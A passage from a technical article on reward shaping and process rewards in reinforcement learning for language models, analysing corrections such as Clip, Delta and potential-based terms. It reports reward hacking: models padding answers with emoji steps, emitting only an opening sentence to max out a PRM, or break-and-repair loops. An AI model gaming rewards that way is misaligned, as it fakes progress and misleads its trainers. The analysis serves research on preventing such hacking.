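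Clip sets a threshold η and replaces each score r_k by min(r_k − η, 0). A step that scores above the threshold gets 0, and a step below it gets a negative reward equal to the shortfall. Adding steps can therefore never increase the total, but it can lower it without limit. With η = 0.5, the totals in the worked tree are −0.2 for A1, 0 for A2, −0.5 for B1 and −0.8 for B2. These totals are still unequal, and the wrong answer A2 still overtakes A1, though at w = 5 instead of w = 2.

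Combining Clip and Delta brings the totals closer to equal. Applying Clip and then Delta makes the total equal to the clipped score of the first step, so every answer whose first step passes the threshold has a total of zero.

The experiments trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics questions and tested it on MATH. The first column of results gives its accuracy when it always picks the most probable token, and the second when it samples.

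| Training reward | Most probable token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Outcome only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Outcome + process scores | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Outcome + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Outcome + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Outcome + Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

The figures for uncorrected process scores come from the first pass through the training data, because accuracy fell further after that. One answer from such a run shows that the model had learned to raise its return by adding short steps. It began with ordinary steps that scored above 0.9, then added steps consisting of a single word or an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but there were so many that the return reached 146, while the reward for a correct answer was 5. Standardizing the scores, a common practice, only delayed the collapse. Accuracy was 29.7% after the second pass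 and 12.4% after the fifth.

Both corrections prevented the collapse, but their advantage over the outcome reward alone was much smaller, at most 0.9 points when the most probable token was always chosen and 1.4 points with sampling. In a wider comparison of six Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination beat the outcome reward on every measure for five models and on all but one for the sixth. Clip stabilized training about as well as Delta did even though it leaves the totals unequal, so the results don't show that equal totals are what helps. Under both corrections, extra steps no longer increase the total reward.

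### Dividing up the outcome reward

A developer can also divide the outcome reward R(y) among the steps instead of adding step rewards to it. If the shares for each answer add up to R(y), every policy keeps its expected return. This is the same as adding the shares to the original reward and subtracting R(y) at the last step, so the net bonus is zero.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) introduced this idea for delayed rewards in *RUDDER*. They trained a network to predict the final return from the sequence so far and rewarded each step with the change in that prediction. *RED* does something similar for language models, using the change in an existing reward model's score from one prefix to the next.

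Suppose the predictions in the worked tree are 0.5 at the prompt, 0.7 at A and 0.3 at B. Step A then has a reward of 0.2, and the step after it has a reward of 0.3 if the answer is correct and −0.7 if it is wrong. The total is 0.5 for a correct answer and −0.5 for a wrong one, whether the path goes through A or B, because the predictions in between cancel. However, the value at the finished answer has to be the true outcome reward. If the network predicts 0.2 for a wrong answer and the developer uses that prediction instead, the answer's total is 0.2 too high.

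*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead divides the reward among tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model drew on each token when it computed its score. The weights add up to 1, so the shares add up to the reward. But the model computes the weights from the finished answer, so a token's share again depends on later tokens.

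Dividing each answer's reward among its steps can make the reward-to-go favor the worse of two answers that differ only in their last step. For example, the better answer might have a reward of 1, with 90% assigned to the shared beginning and 10% to the last step, while the worse answer has a reward of 0.5, with 20% assigned to the beginning and 80% to the last step. The reward-to-go at the last step is then 0.1 for the better answer and 0.4 for the worse one. This can't happen when the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, because a wrong answer has no reward to divide. Prediction differences avoid the problem for any reward, since each prediction depends only on the prefix.

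All these methods preserve the undiscounted return. When γ is below 1, moving part of a reward to an earlier step increases its discounted value, which gives an advantage to answers that receive shares of their reward early.

### Ranking 84,000 logged answers

In 2026, Forbes and colleagues compared the corrections on VersaPRM, a collection of about 84,000 answers to 5,750 questions. Each answer is marked as correct or wrong, and each line of its reasoning has a label of +1 or −1. The labels can easily outweigh the outcome reward of 1, since those in a ten-line answer can add up to any even number from −10 to 10. For each question, they checked which answers had the highest return under each reward. The table gives the results as percentages of all answers.

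| Reward | Correct, ranked top | Correct, below top | Wrong, ranked top | Wrong, below top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Mean subtraction | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

A correct answer below the top violates the guarantee of full invariance, and a wrong answer at the top violates the guarantee of safe inclusion if the question also has a correct answer. Under the original scores, 86% of the correct answers fell below the top.

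Delta seems to make the second error worse, raising it from 3.2% to 13.5%. Much of this increase comes from ties, because Delta's total is the label of the first line, which has only two possible values. About 9.5 answers per question rank top under Delta, compared with 1.5 under the original scores. But the share of top-ranked answers that are wrong falls from 30% to 21% under Delta.

Some of the remaining errors must come from questions with no correct answer in the collection. Ties aside, when a wrong answer outranks every correct answer to a question, all of that question's correct answers fall below the top. Only about 500 correct answers fall below the top under Delta, so this happens in at most about 500 questions. At some 15 answers per question, those questions account for at most roughly 7,000 of the 11,300 wrong answers that Delta ranks top. The rest probably come from questions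 with only wrong answers. Under mean subtraction, all answers to such questions have a return of zero, and the comparison counts only positive returns as top, so these questions produce no errors.

Mean subtraction makes every return equal the outcome reward, so its zeros follow from the algebra and confirm only that the calculation is right. Forbes and colleagues ranked existing answers by their whole returns and did not train a model on the corrected rewards. Their comparison therefore doesn't test what happens when an algorithm uses reward-to-go, where mean subtraction can favour a wrong step. It also doesn't cover new answers that a model might find during training.

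### Training on process scores alone

All these corrections rely on an outcome reward. Without one, equal totals would make every answer optimal and leave nothing to learn, so a developer who trains only on process scores has to let the totals differ. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way, using GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, to find out what two process reward models actually reward.

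The first process reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates the probability of success after each step, and the reward for an answer was the model's score at the last step. This reward is a potential difference with a non-zero terminal potential, because the changes in the score add up to the final score minus the starting score. The reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 in training, while accuracy never exceeded about 4%.

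To find out what training had improved, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's answers to problems from the following year's competition without changing the mathematics. The average reward on these problems was 0.246 for the untrained model and 0.641 for the trained one. Rephrasing lowered the trained model's average to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395 gain (43%) depended on wording alone. The rest of the gain remained after rephrasing, but that doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, since few of the answers were correct.

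The second model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, identifies the first wrong step, and the reward was the lowest step score. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1 and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no error for the process reward model to penalize.

The Skywork run shows that the reward can rise eightfold without any corresponding gain in correct answers. It doesn't show how much accuracy a stronger model would lose, because the base model could solve almost none of these problems before training. The Qwen run is clearer, because an empty answer reached the highest possible reward. Adding an outcome reward of 1 for correct answers, and giving the process score (between 0 and 1) a weight below 1, would have made every empty answer score lower than a correct one. Training might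 still not have found the correct answers, and on problems the model can't solve, an empty answer would still have earned the highest reward available.

### A bonus that only correct answers receive

Another way to protect the outcome is to pay the bonus only when the answer is correct. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, trained a "thinking reward model" that scores the organization and efficiency of a whole chain of reasoning. It learned from pairs of correct answers, so that its score would reflect the quality of the reasoning and not just the result. They combine its score q(y) with the outcome reward as follows:

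R(y) · [1 − α + α · σ(q(y))]

R(y) is 1 or 0, the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α is 0.2. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets a reward between 0.8 and 1.

This reward is not fully invariant, although Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that it has the same set of optimal policies as R. Two correct answers with σ-values of 0.9 and 0.5 are both optimal under R, but they earn 0.98 and 0.90 under this reward, so only the first remains optimal.

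Their proof writes the bonus as a difference of potentials and sums it along the answer. With a potential of zero at the prompt, the sum is γ^T times the thinking score of the finished answer. This terminal potential differs between correct answers, so the totals are unequal. The proof then applies the 1999 argument, which requires that term to be the same for every answer. Their choice of potential is also a problem, because it is zero at every prefix of a wrong answer and equal to the thinking score at every prefix of a correct one. In the worked tree, prefix A belongs to both kinds of answer, so its potential would need two values.

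Safe inclusion holds. A correct answer earns at least 0.8 and a wrong one earns nothing, so whenever a correct answer exists, only correct answers can be optimal. The method needs this property rather than full invariance, because the thinking reward is supposed to make the model prefer well-organized solutions to muddled ones, and full invariance would leave both equally optimal.

The protection is weaker for a model that can't reach the optimum. Suppose one policy solves 90% of the problems with an average σ-value of 0.2 on its correct answers, and another solves 85% with an average of 0.9. Their expected rewards are 0.9 × 0.84 = 0.756 and 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.833, so the less accurate policy has the higher reward. At α = 0.2, a policy can lose almost a fifth of its accuracy without losing reward if its style improves enough.

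The experiments don't suggest that this happened. Zhang and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested each on five mathematics benchmarks and five in science and general reasoning. Compared with the outcome reward alone, the thinking reward raised every model's average on both groups of benchmarks, by 2.0 to 3.9 points. Using scores from an ordinary process reward model, ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, in the same formula also raised all six averages, by 0.2 to 2.8 points. In the MATH experiments with uncorrected process scores, accuracy had collapsed. The two studies used different models and scores, but gating removes the incentive behind that collapse, because padding earns nothing for a wrong answer and can't raise the reward for a correct one above 1.

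### A reward for useful tool calls

*TACO* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful claim about a similar reward. Its agent answers questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge part of them. To measure whether a tool call helped, the model is asked for a short answer before the call and again after it has reasoned about the result. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. The reward for the call is the second score minus the first, so it is 2 if the call turned a wrong answer into a correct one and −2 for the reverse.

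In an appendix, Feng and colleagues treat the score as a potential Φ and the tool reward as Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the states before and after the tool call. They cite the 1999 theorem and include a condition that many others omit, that the potential must be zero at the end. The agent receives only the tool reward, which doesn't meet this condition by itself. To make all totals equal, the agent would also have to receive Φ(s₁) − Φ(x) for its reasoning before the call and lose Φ(s₂) at the end.

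If a developer simply added this reward to the outcome, a correct answer the model knew before the call would gain nothing, while one it found only afterwards would gain 2w, so full invariance would fail. Safe inclusion would hold as long as the second short answer matches the final one, because a wrong final answer then can't have a positive tool reward.

TACO's training differs from this simple sum. It standardizes the two rewards separately within each group of answers, gives the tool reward a weight of 0.15, and drops it when a call was misleading. It also withholds the outcome reward from parts of the answer that did not affect the result. Feng and colleagues give the standardization and the imperfect probes as reasons to regard the theorem as "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee". That description is accurate, but the missing terms are another reason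 for it.

They also prove that the model can't raise the tool reward by writing its answer early, because this raises both scores equally and leaves their difference unchanged. In a supporting ablation, rewarding the sum of the two scores instead of the difference lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 72.0% to 67.5%. The proof doesn't cover a model that holds back a correct answer until after the call, which would lower only the first score and earn the full reward for a call it didn't need. The reported training shows no sign of this. The agent's responses shortened from about 720 to 640 tokens, and it answered faster than the other tool-using models in the comparison.

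## How step rewards change training when the optimum stays the same

Step rewards don't change the optimal policies if they add up to the same total for every finished answer. Giving the whole bonus at the last token, or dropping it, would leave the same policies optimal. An algorithm that could average over every possible answer would gain nothing from step rewards. But real algorithms work from a handful of sampled answers per prompt, and many also rely on a second network's predictions, so step rewards with equal totals can still speed up training or make it fail.

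### The expected update depends only on the totals

Most reinforcement learning for language models follows a policy gradient: the algorithm estimates how the expected return J changes with each parameter of the network, and moves the parameters in the direction that raises it. Write ∇ for the list of these derivatives. For a single prompt and γ = 1,

∇J = Σ ∇π(y) [R(y) + B(y)]

Because ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), this sum is an average over answers that the model itself writes. The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, so

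∇J = E[ Σ_t (R(y) + B(y)) ∇log π(a_t | h_t) ]

where a_t is the token chosen at prefix h_t. The return of the whole answer multiplies every token's term, and the step rewards enter only through their total B(y).

Many algorithms weight each token by its reward-to-go instead, which leaves out the rewards F₀ + … + F_(t−1) from before the token. At h_t those rewards are already fixed, so they contribute the same number whatever token comes next. Averaged over the next token, the omitted part is

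(F₀ + … + F_(t−1)) Σ_a π(a | h_t) ∇log π(a | h_t) = (F₀ + … + F_(t−1)) ∇ Σ_a π(a | h_t) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the derivative of a constant is zero. Whole returns and reward-to-go therefore give the same expected gradient, provided that each step reward is fixed once its step is taken. Mean subtraction breaks this condition, since its early rewards depend on later steps.

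In the worked tree, suppose the model has written A and chooses A1 or A2 with equal probability. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to A1's logit is 0.5 if the model writes A1 and −0.5 if it writes A2. With the original scores at w = 1, the whole returns are 1.9 and 1.4, so the expected gradient is 0.25 × 1.9 − 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.125. The rewards-to-go are 1.3 and 0.8, which give the same gradient because the 0.6 for A is in both whole returns and cancels. The outcome reward alone gives 0.25, so the original scores halve the gradient towards the correct answer. The zero-total version, which gives 0.6 for A and subtracts it at the next step, has rewards-to-go of 0.4 and −0.6, so its expected gradient is also 0.25.

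If two step rewards add up to the same total over each complete response, up to a constant for each prompt, they give the same expected gradient at every policy. Training runs with either reward that start from the same model and follow exact gradients would therefore pass through the same sequence of policies, which is a stronger result than having the same optimum.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, use the same cancellation in the other direction. They start from reward-to-go and add the past rewards back in to get the return of the whole response. Their Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem states that a single response-level reward gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient that the true, unknown token rewards would produce. They conclude that GRPO and similar algorithms can already model token-level rewards,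 and that developers can concentrate on improving the response-level reward.

The theorem requires the response-level reward to equal the sum of the token rewards, discounted if γ is below 1, and each token reward to depend only on the prefix and the token. A verifier's 1 or 0 is generally not the sum of a process reward model's scores, so training on the verifier alone doesn't estimate the gradient that those scores would give. A developer who has the scores can add them up and give the total as a reward at the end, but can't recover them from an outcome reward that wasn't computed from them. He and colleagues recommend summing the scores this way. They also remark that giving each token reward at its own position may help early in training, although the two treatments are equivalent in theory.

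### A potential as a baseline

An unbiased estimate is correct on average, but any single estimate can be far off. If a potential Φ is zero at every finished answer, the step rewards after a prefix h sum to −Φ(h), so the undiscounted reward-to-go at h is R(y) − Φ(h) instead of R(y).

The potential therefore acts as a baseline that can differ between prefixes. It cancels from the expected gradient by the same argument as for past rewards. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove this for general decision processes, provided the potential is the same at all terminal states. They also show that the potential can lower or raise the variance of the gradient estimates.

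Both outcomes are possible at prefix A. With the outcome reward alone, sampling A1 gives an estimate of 0.5 for A1's logit, and sampling A2 gives 0. The average, 0.25, is correct, but no single sample equals it.

| Φ(A) | Estimate if the model writes A1 | Estimate if it writes A2 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.0025 |
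| 2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

A potential of 0.6 removes 96% of the variance, while a potential of 2 makes it nine times as large. Gupta and colleagues show that, for an episode with one decision, a positive potential increases the variance whenever the potential is more than twice the reward of every action. They warn that this can happen when the potential is the value of optimal play and the current policy is still poor.

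GRPO's baseline is the group average, which is the same at every token. According to He and colleagues, a separate baseline for each prefix should give smoother gradients in reasoning tasks, where good prefixes are much more likely to end well than bad ones. A potential can supply such a baseline, but only if the algorithm uses reward-to-go.

### A potential as a set of starting estimates

In other algorithms, a potential acts as an initial guess about which states are good. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each move, it shifts the estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares a Q-learner that receives potential-based rewards and starts from estimates Q₀(s, a) with one that receives no shaping and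 starts from Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s).

If the shaped and unshaped learners have the same experiences, they make identical corrections at every step. In the zero-total version of the worked tree, suppose the shaped learner's estimates all start at 0. When it moves from A to A1, it receives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which is 0.4 above its estimate. The unshaped learner receives 1, which is also 0.4 above its starting estimate of 0.6. After these equal corrections, the two sets of estimates still differ by exactly Φ, so the next corrections are equal too, and by induction so are all later ones.

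Adding Φ(s) to the estimate for every action in a state doesn't change the differences between the estimates. Most rules for choosing actions use only those differences, including the rule of always taking the action with the highest estimate, so the two learners also behave alike. Wiewiora concluded that with a finite table of states, a developer might as well set the starting estimates directly. He also noted that starting estimates strongly affect how long an agent takes to find a goal for the first time. If they are too low, the search time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions, so a badly chosen potential can slow learning even though it preserves the optimum.

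A language model trained with GRPO has no such table. The closest counterpart is the critic in algorithms that train one.

### Critics, short returns and clipping

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm with a critic, computes at each step the difference

reward + V(next) − V(current)

where V is the critic's prediction and γ = 1. It weights a token by this difference plus the later ones, multiplying the difference k steps ahead by λ^k. At λ = 1, the weights include everything up to the end of the answer. He and colleagues give 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range, which reduces variance but introduces bias while the critic is inaccurate.

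That bias lets step rewards with equal totals change the direction of training. At λ = 0.95, a difference 100 tokens ahead is weighted by about 0.006. If an untrained critic predicts 0 everywhere, an outcome reward 100 tokens away hardly affects the current token, but a step reward for that token counts in full. At λ = 0, the zero-total rewards in the worked tree would give step A a weight of 0.6 and step B a weight of 0.1. The model would shift towards A, although both steps can lead to a correct answer and all four totals are equal.

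The shift is temporary if the critic learns the shaped values. An accurate critic then predicts V − Φ, and the potentials in its predictions cancel those in the step reward, as Khabibullaev and Dandekar show, so the advantage estimate is the same as without shaping. A good potential therefore helps mainly while the critic is still inaccurate, which is also when a misleading one does harm.

The program that generates answers often assigns slightly different token probabilities than the program that trains the model, and the policy may have changed since the answers were sampled. Algorithms correct for this by multiplying each term in the update by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. They usually clip this ratio, which means keeping it within set limits. Han and Hu show that when the ratio is clipped, adding a constant to every reward is no longer harmless.

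For example, suppose the sampling policy gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the policy being trained gives them 0.8 and 0.2. For the first token's logit, the derivatives of the log-probabilities are 0.2 and −0.8. With the exact probability ratios, 1.6 and 0.4, a constant reward of 1 contributes 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0. If the algorithm clips the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2, the contribution is 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.2. Subtracting a potential of 0.6 would add 0.12 to the estimated gradient, regardless of which token is better. Han and Hu restore the invariance by also subtracting the mean of the weighted derivatives.

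Discounted training often has a similar flaw. The exact gradient of a discounted return multiplies the term for step t by γ^t, but popular implementations omit this factor. At γ = 0.99, the omission gives the 200th token about 7.4 times its correct weight relative to the first. Gupta and colleagues prove their baseline result for this common version of the update, so omitting the factor doesn't by itself make the expected update depend on the potential.

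### Two experiments with language models

In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of giving the same total reward. They fine-tuned four open models on 100,000 example answers, then continued with reinforcement learning. The reward for a token was its log-probability under the fine-tuned model minus its log-probability under a checkpoint from halfway through fine-tuning. One version gave this reward at each token and used reward-to-go, while the other gave the entire sum at the end. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with those of the fine-tuned model, so a 50% win rate means no improvement.

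| Model | AlpacaEval, paid per token | AlpacaEval, paid at the end | Arena-Hard, paid per token | Arena-Hard, paid at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 57.9% | 62.5% | 60.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.9% | 55.2% | 54.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 46.6% | 60.7% | 49.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 65.6% | 58.9% | 58.0% |

With exact gradients the two versions would have trained identically, so the gaps must come from sampling noise and from clipping and similar features of the training software. The gaps are between 0.6 and 2.7 points for three models and 14 points for Mistral, which did worse than before training when the reward came at the end. All four models used the same training settings, which may have suited Mistral badly, so I don't treat its gap as typical.

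In *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, Tran, Yao and Yu (2025) build step-level credit from the prefix tree. Their procedure, Prefix-to-Tree, merges the shared beginnings of the answers that GRPO has already sampled for a prompt. The value of a prefix is the average outcome of the sampled answers that begin with it. Suppose that of six answers, four begin with A, three of them correct, and two begin with B, both wrong. The values are then 0.5 at the prompt, 0.75 at A and 0 at B.

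Their training algorithm, TEMPO, adds the change in value at each token to GRPO's usual weight:

[R(y) − group average + V(next) − V(current)] / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the example, step A gains 0.25 and step B loses 0.5 before the division. Where the sampled answers don't branch, the value doesn't change and the extra term is zero. TEMPO needs no critic or process reward model, and it uses only the outcomes that GRPO already has.

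The extra term, the change in value, does not sum to zero over an answer, because V at a finished answer is its outcome. Each token's weight includes only the change at that token, not the later ones. Ignoring the division, at a prefix that n of the G sampled answers share, GRPO's part contributes on average 1 − 1/G times the true gradient for the next token, and the change in value contributes another 1 − 1/n. With six answers, a prefix that all six share gets twice the weight of a prefix that only one reaches. On average, TEMPO therefore pushes the choice at each prefix in the same direction as GRPO, but puts more emphasis on early forks.

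With six answers per prompt, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% on MATH when trained with TEMPO and 87.6% with GRPO. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 79.2% with TEMPO and 76.1% with GRPO. TEMPO reached GRPO's best accuracy 1.4 and 1.6 times as fast in running time. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the gain was 4.6 points in the main comparison on MATH, but only about 0.5 to 2 points in a separate test with groups of three to nine answers. Tran and colleagues report that prompts with more branches improved faster, which fits their explanation, though such prompts may differ in other ways, such as difficulty.

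### When failure pays at once

The most direct tests of how potentials affect learning come from small control tasks. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained PPO agents on 9 × 9 grids containing a line of wall or lava with a single opening. The agents had no memory and saw only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 area near them. The researchers ran each condition ten times, for 160 runs in total, and fixed the main comparisons in advance. One potential was the negative straight-line distance to the goal, and another the negative length of the shortest open path.

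The main measure was the average success rate over training. On the lava grid with the larger view, it was 0.56 without shaping, 0.84 with the path potential and 0.45 with the straight-line potential. With the smaller view, the figures were 0.44, 0.79 and 0.45. The path potential's advantage over no shaping was only just significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference on this grid, but it lowered the rate from 0.94 to 0.82 on the wall grid with the smaller view.

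Shaping also increased deaths early in training. Both potentials are negative until the episode ends and zero at a terminal state, so a step into lava earns −Φ(s), a positive reward. Halfway to the goal under the straight-line potential, that step earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. The shaping rewards have the same discounted total over a whole episode whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never optimal. But an agent with an untrained critic and short returns responds mostly to the immediate reward of 0.5 for stepping into lava.

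| Share of early training episodes that end in lava | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% |

The same oddity arises with reward machines, which describe a task as a set of stages with rewards for moving between them. In one example, a robot has to fetch coffee and deliver it without breaking any decorations. With γ = 0.9, one automatic shaping method gives a potential of −0.9 before the robot has the coffee, −1 once it has it, and 0 when the episode ends. Picking up the coffee then earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0, whereas breaking a decoration before that, which ends the episode in failure, earns 0.9.

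If the potential Φ(h) is negative, a language model would get an immediate positive reward of −Φ(h) for ending its answer, whether or not the answer is right. The potential acts only as a baseline when training uses full returns, but with a poor critic and λ below 1, this reward could teach the model to stop early.

### Shifting the potential

One way to change these immediate rewards is to add a constant c to the potential of every unfinished state. The reward for each step before the last then falls by (1 − γ)c, and the reward for the last step falls by c. The discounted total falls by c on every path that ends, so the optimum stays the same.

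*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the constant can matter to Q-learning. If every estimate starts at Q₀, the first visit to a state raises the estimate for an action only if its reward exceeds (1 − γ)Q₀. In an experiment on a 25 × 25 grid, the potential was the true value of each state, which is the best possible choice. Agents with starting estimates of 0 found the goal quickly, and starting estimates of 0.01 made their performance steadier. With starting estimates of −1 or 1, they failed to converge within 100,000 steps. In further grid experiments where only the goal gave a reward, shifting the potential to match the starting estimates was the only tested shift that solved this problem.

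The shift can backfire at the end of an episode. When each move had a reward of -1, the matching shift made the potentials strongly negative, so ending an episode anywhere gave a large reward. Some agents kept returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time. In Mountain Car, where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, agents using neural networks instead of tables succeeded reliably with only two of the tested shifts.

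In undiscounted language-model training, (1 − γ)c is zero, so adding a constant c to the potential changes only the last step's reward. With full returns, this shift acts as a constant baseline.

In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments on the wall grid with the smaller view, three of the ten runs with the path potential never learned and went round in loops, while all ten runs without shaping learned. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward (2.51 to 2.77) than one that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14), because a negative potential adds a little reward for every step of delay. They tried to fix this by shifting the potential by 1, which made each step of delay reduce the reward instead, but two of ten runs still never learned. One explanation they suggest but did not test is that the critic couldn't learn V − Φ, because Φ depends on the agent's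 position on the full map and the critic received only the nearby squares as input. A language model's critic can receive the whole prefix, and Φ depends only on the prefix in a prefix tree, but the critic may still fail to learn Φ.

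## When the tree or the sum does not describe the training

The tree argument rests on four assumptions: the state is the whole prefix, only the model's own tokens extend it, the step rewards stay fixed, and training adds them up. The first two often fail for agents that use tools, and the other two fail under some training methods.

### Different histories, same state

The states no longer form a tree if different histories can lead to the same state. This can happen when a developer defines a coding agent's state as the current contents of the files it edits, or when an agent replaces its early context with a summary or drops it at a length limit.

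Suppose an agent has to write a function and a test for it. Each of the two steps earns 0.4 if it writes the test first and 0.1 if it writes the function first. The final files are identical, but the rewards total 0.8 in the first history and 0.2 in the second. The running totals are a potential over histories, but no potential over file states can reproduce the rewards, because the same files would need both values. In Jenner and colleagues' terms, the diamond formed by the two paths has a curl of 0.6.

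Every step reward has a potential over histories, so having one guarantees nothing. A potential over file states guarantees that all routes to the same files give the same total reward, so a loop adds nothing. This matters because files can return to an earlier state, although text can't. Suppose the agent receives 0.2 whenever a test starts to pass and loses nothing when it starts to fail. The agent can then break and repair the same code repeatedly, gaining 0.2 each time. If the potential is 0.2 times the number of passing tests, the agent loses 0.2 when it breaks the code and regains it with the repair, for a net reward of zero.

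Different final files can still earn different totals unless the potential is zero at the end. If it is, either kind of potential preserves the objective for every policy. This includes policies that see only a summary, because each of them is also a rule for acting on histories.

The two kinds of potential differ again if the algorithm uses a critic that takes only the files as input. Suppose two routes lead to identical files, and the agent has earned 0.8 if it wrote the test first and 0.2 if it wrote the function first. It must then submit its work, which gives a reward of −0.8 after the first route and −0.2 after the second, so both totals are zero. Because the files are identical, the critic predicts the same value V in both cases. If training credits each route with its rewards so far plus V, writing the test first is worth 0.8 + V and writing the function first is worth 0.2 + V. The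 first route looks better by 0.6 whatever V is, so a more accurate V doesn't help. Whole-episode returns avoid the error, as does a critic that takes the whole history as input. A potential over the files also avoids it, because both routes then have the same total reward when they reach the same files.

*PGPO* (2026), a method for agents that act over many turns, takes this last approach. It estimates each potential from a group of visits to the same "anchor state", so histories that reach that state share one value.

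### Tool results and user replies

Tool results and user replies add branches that the model doesn't choose, but the prefixes still form a tree, so the running total is still a potential. In the earlier search example, the tool returns one of two equally likely pages, which earn +1 and −1. If the potential is 0 before the search, it is 1 at the prefix with the first page and −1 at the prefix with the second.

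What changes is the model's control over the totals. *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms* studies such trees in card games, where the deal and a fixed opponent's moves are random. It writes a policy's value as an average of the returns at the leaves, weighted by their probabilities. For a policy that also chooses at random, the expected total bonus is

E[B] = Σ q(y) π(y) B(y)

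where π(y) is the product of the model's probabilities for its own tokens, q(y) is the product of the probabilities of the tool results and replies, and y now includes those results.

A bonus leaves the optimal policies unchanged for every outcome reward exactly when this average is the same for every policy. If it is the same, the bonus adds the same constant to every policy's expected return. If two policies have different averages and R is 0 everywhere, both are optimal without the bonus, but the one with the lower average is not optimal with it. Safe inclusion also fails when R = −B/2, because the policies with the lowest average bonus are optimal under the original reward, while those with the highest are optimal under the shaped reward, R + B = B/2.

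The search bonus passes this test, although its totals differ. It passes even if the model can search twice and stops after the first search whenever its total is positive. The model then ends with +1 half the time, 0 a quarter of the time and −2 a quarter of the time, which averages 0. In general, a bonus that passes is the sum of a shaping term whose potential is zero at the end and a term that averages to zero over the tool's results, whatever the model writes.

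However, the test depends on the odds. If the first page appears 60% of the time, each search is worth 0.2 on average. Ten searches are then worth 2, twice the reward for a correct answer. The model may also influence the odds. For example, a bonus of 1 whenever a user says thank you favours any wording that makes thanks more likely, whether or not the answer is right.

Developers rarely know these odds. Setting the potential to zero at the end makes them irrelevant, because the shaping rewards then add up to −Φ(x) on every branch. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the result for a controller that manages the software around a frozen language model, where the randomness comes from the model's outputs. For every policy, the shaped value equals the task value minus the average starting potential. The paper's experiments set the potential to zero everywhere and reward only the final quality, so they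 don't test shaping.

Equal averages also leave more noise than equal totals do. The search bonus has a variance of 1, while an outcome reward of 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. With only a few sampled answers per prompt, luck with the search could account for most of the difference in the answers' scores.

### Potentials that change over time

Developers may retrain a process reward model while the language model is learning, so the same step can earn 0.6 early in training and 0.9 later. By contrast, a potential that depends on the current step of a plan keeps the same rule as its input changes, so *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* treats it as a fixed potential over a larger state.

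Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the rule itself can change without affecting the optimal policies. Their shaping term is

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s, and t′ is the time at which it arrived in s′. The potential of each state along the way enters the sum on arrival and leaves it on departure, both times with its value on arrival. The sum therefore still telescopes to −Φ(s₀, t₀), provided that the potential at the end of an episode is zero.

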